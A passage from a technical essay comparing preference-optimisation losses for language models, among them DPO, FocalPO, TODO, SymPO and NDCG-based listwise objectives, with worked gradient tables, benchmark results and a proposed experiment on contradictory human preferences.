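Reducing the number of violations, which raises ranking accuracy, can still produce a worse chatbot. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's responses rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the gaps too much can damage the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining.

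### Giving badly misranked pairs less weight

Given the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reasoned that training should put less weight on them. FocalPO multiplies the logistic loss, -log p, by p raised to a small power (0.05 in the experiments), where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed judgement. This factor is near 1 when the model agrees with the label and shrinks as the disagreement grows.

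In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite aim, which is to adjust the model more when it has misjudged a pair. Their method adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model and, when a comparison has a clear winner, subtracts 0.5 from the gap before applying the logistic loss. The next table compares the pulls of four losses.

| Score gap for the preferred response | -20 | -10 | -4 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
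|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| FocalPO | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Shifted logistic (TODO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

FocalPO is much closer to the logistic loss than to arc counting. Its loss at a gap of -4 is 3.3, compared with 4.0 for DPO, and it keeps rising until the gap reaches about -20. Under the FocalPO formula, the gradient is largest at a gap of about -2.2, where the model clearly misranks the pair, although Liu, Yu and colleagues describe it as largest near zero.

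FocalPO and TODO are also less opposed than they sound, since both reduce the weight of misranked pairs relative to correctly ranked ones. Under DPO, a pair with a gap of -1 has 2.7 times the gradient weight of a pair with a gap of 1. The ratio is 2.5 for FocalPO and 2.2 for TODO. TODO gives misranked pairs more weight than DPO does, but it increases the weight of correctly ranked pairs by a larger proportion.

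The researchers tested FocalPO on two chat benchmarks, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a version of GPT-4. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, and Llama-3-8B on its own responses, which another reward model had judged. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures below are adjusted for response length.

| | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
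|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 33.1% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 33.8% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| FocalPO | 54.7% | 34.6% | 22.5% | 17.1% |

FocalPO also beat KTO and ORPO on every measure. Its only large lead is over DPO, with Llama on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so sampling error alone could produce differences of about a point.

These data don't identify which labels were wrong, so we can't tell whether the gain came from ignoring errors. With Mistral, beta was 0.01, so a gap of -4 would require the log-ratio between the two responses to move by 400 in the wrong direction. Unless many pairs moved that far, FocalPO's pulls would have been almost proportional to DPO's.

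A version of FocalPO that gave extra weight to misranked pairs did worse than DPO. This supports the idea behind FocalPO, but the comparison between the two versions is uneven. The factor that emphasised misranked pairs had an exponent of 1, twenty times the exponent in FocalPO, so it changed the loss much more.

Guo and colleagues report that TODO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, both on held-out data and on RewardBench. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which up to 30% were ties, and TODO did better even when there were no ties. A loss with a stronger pull than DPO on misranked pairs and one with a weaker pull have both beaten DPO, so the strength of that pull may not be what made the difference.

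### Losses on whole lists

When a prompt has more than two responses, a developer can penalise errors in the order of the whole list, but this penalty can still be cardinal. The Plackett-Luce loss, for example, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response. With two responses it is the logistic loss, and with more it still depends on how far apart the responses' scores are.

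In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapt this approach to put the most weight on rejected responses that are nearly as good as the preferred one. On Anthropic's dialogues, they report reward scores similar to those of existing methods but an 89% larger average gap between the preferred response and the others. The larger gap is not evidence of fewer violations, because multiplying every score by 1.89 would widen all the gaps by 89% without changing the order of the responses.

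*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) uses an objective that depends only on order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure for search engines, gives each response a gain based on its grade and multiplies it by a discount based on its position. The usual discount at position k is 1 / log2(k + 1). NDCG then adds up the discounted gains and divides by the highest possible total, so the score is at most 1.

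The discounts for the first four places are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. Swapping two neighbours changes the total by the difference between their gains times the difference between their discounts. For each unit of difference in gain, a mistake between first and second place lowers the total by 0.37, while one between third and fourth lowers it by 0.07. Like arc counting, NDCG does not depend on the size of the model's score gaps, but it penalises an error at the top over five times as much as the same error two places lower.

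Sorting has no useful gradient, so training on NDCG also requires a smooth substitute. The 2024 version of the same paper uses NeuralNDCG, an existing approximation whose pairing of gains with discounts changes gradually with the scores. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) replaces the sorted list with a table of weights, so each position holds a blend of responses instead of a single one.

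Zhao and colleagues report that their method beat existing pairwise and listwise methods on held-out data and general benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, and that NDCG-based training improved ranking accuracy more than Bradley-Terry training did. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* found that NDCG tracked human win rates more closely than existing methods' objectives did.

These results suggest that an order-based objective can work for language models, but they provide little evidence about contradictory preferences. NDCG needs a grade for every response, and grades put the responses in a single order, possibly with ties. Any cycle in people's judgements must therefore be resolved before training. NDCG's success could also come from its emphasis on the top of the list, which arc counting lacks.

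### What the experiments isolate

SymPO's experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the penalty's shape, because they compare several losses on the same data with a known share of flipped labels. They support a bounded loss when many labels are randomly wrong, but do not show how the losses handle real disagreement between people.

One reason is that each prompt in these datasets has only two responses. If people are unevenly split and the model can set the gap freely, the logistic loss and arc counting rank the same response first. The difference in the running example, where one penalty puts B second and the other puts C second, can arise only with at least three responses to the same prompt. With two, the losses can still produce different models, but only through shared parameters, limited data or the course of training.

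Lanctot and colleagues use data with many options and real disagreement, and they measure how far their rankings are from the Kemeny ranking. But they give each option its own score, which avoids the difficulties of a neural network that has to generalise to new text.

In a more informative experiment, researchers would collect several judgements on every pair among three or more responses to each prompt. They could then train the same network with the logistic loss and with the sigmoid loss, tuning beta and the learning rate separately for each. They could count violations on new judgements to see whether the sigmoid loss reduces them, and ask people to compare the two policies' responses to see whether they prefer those from the policy trained with the sigmoid loss.
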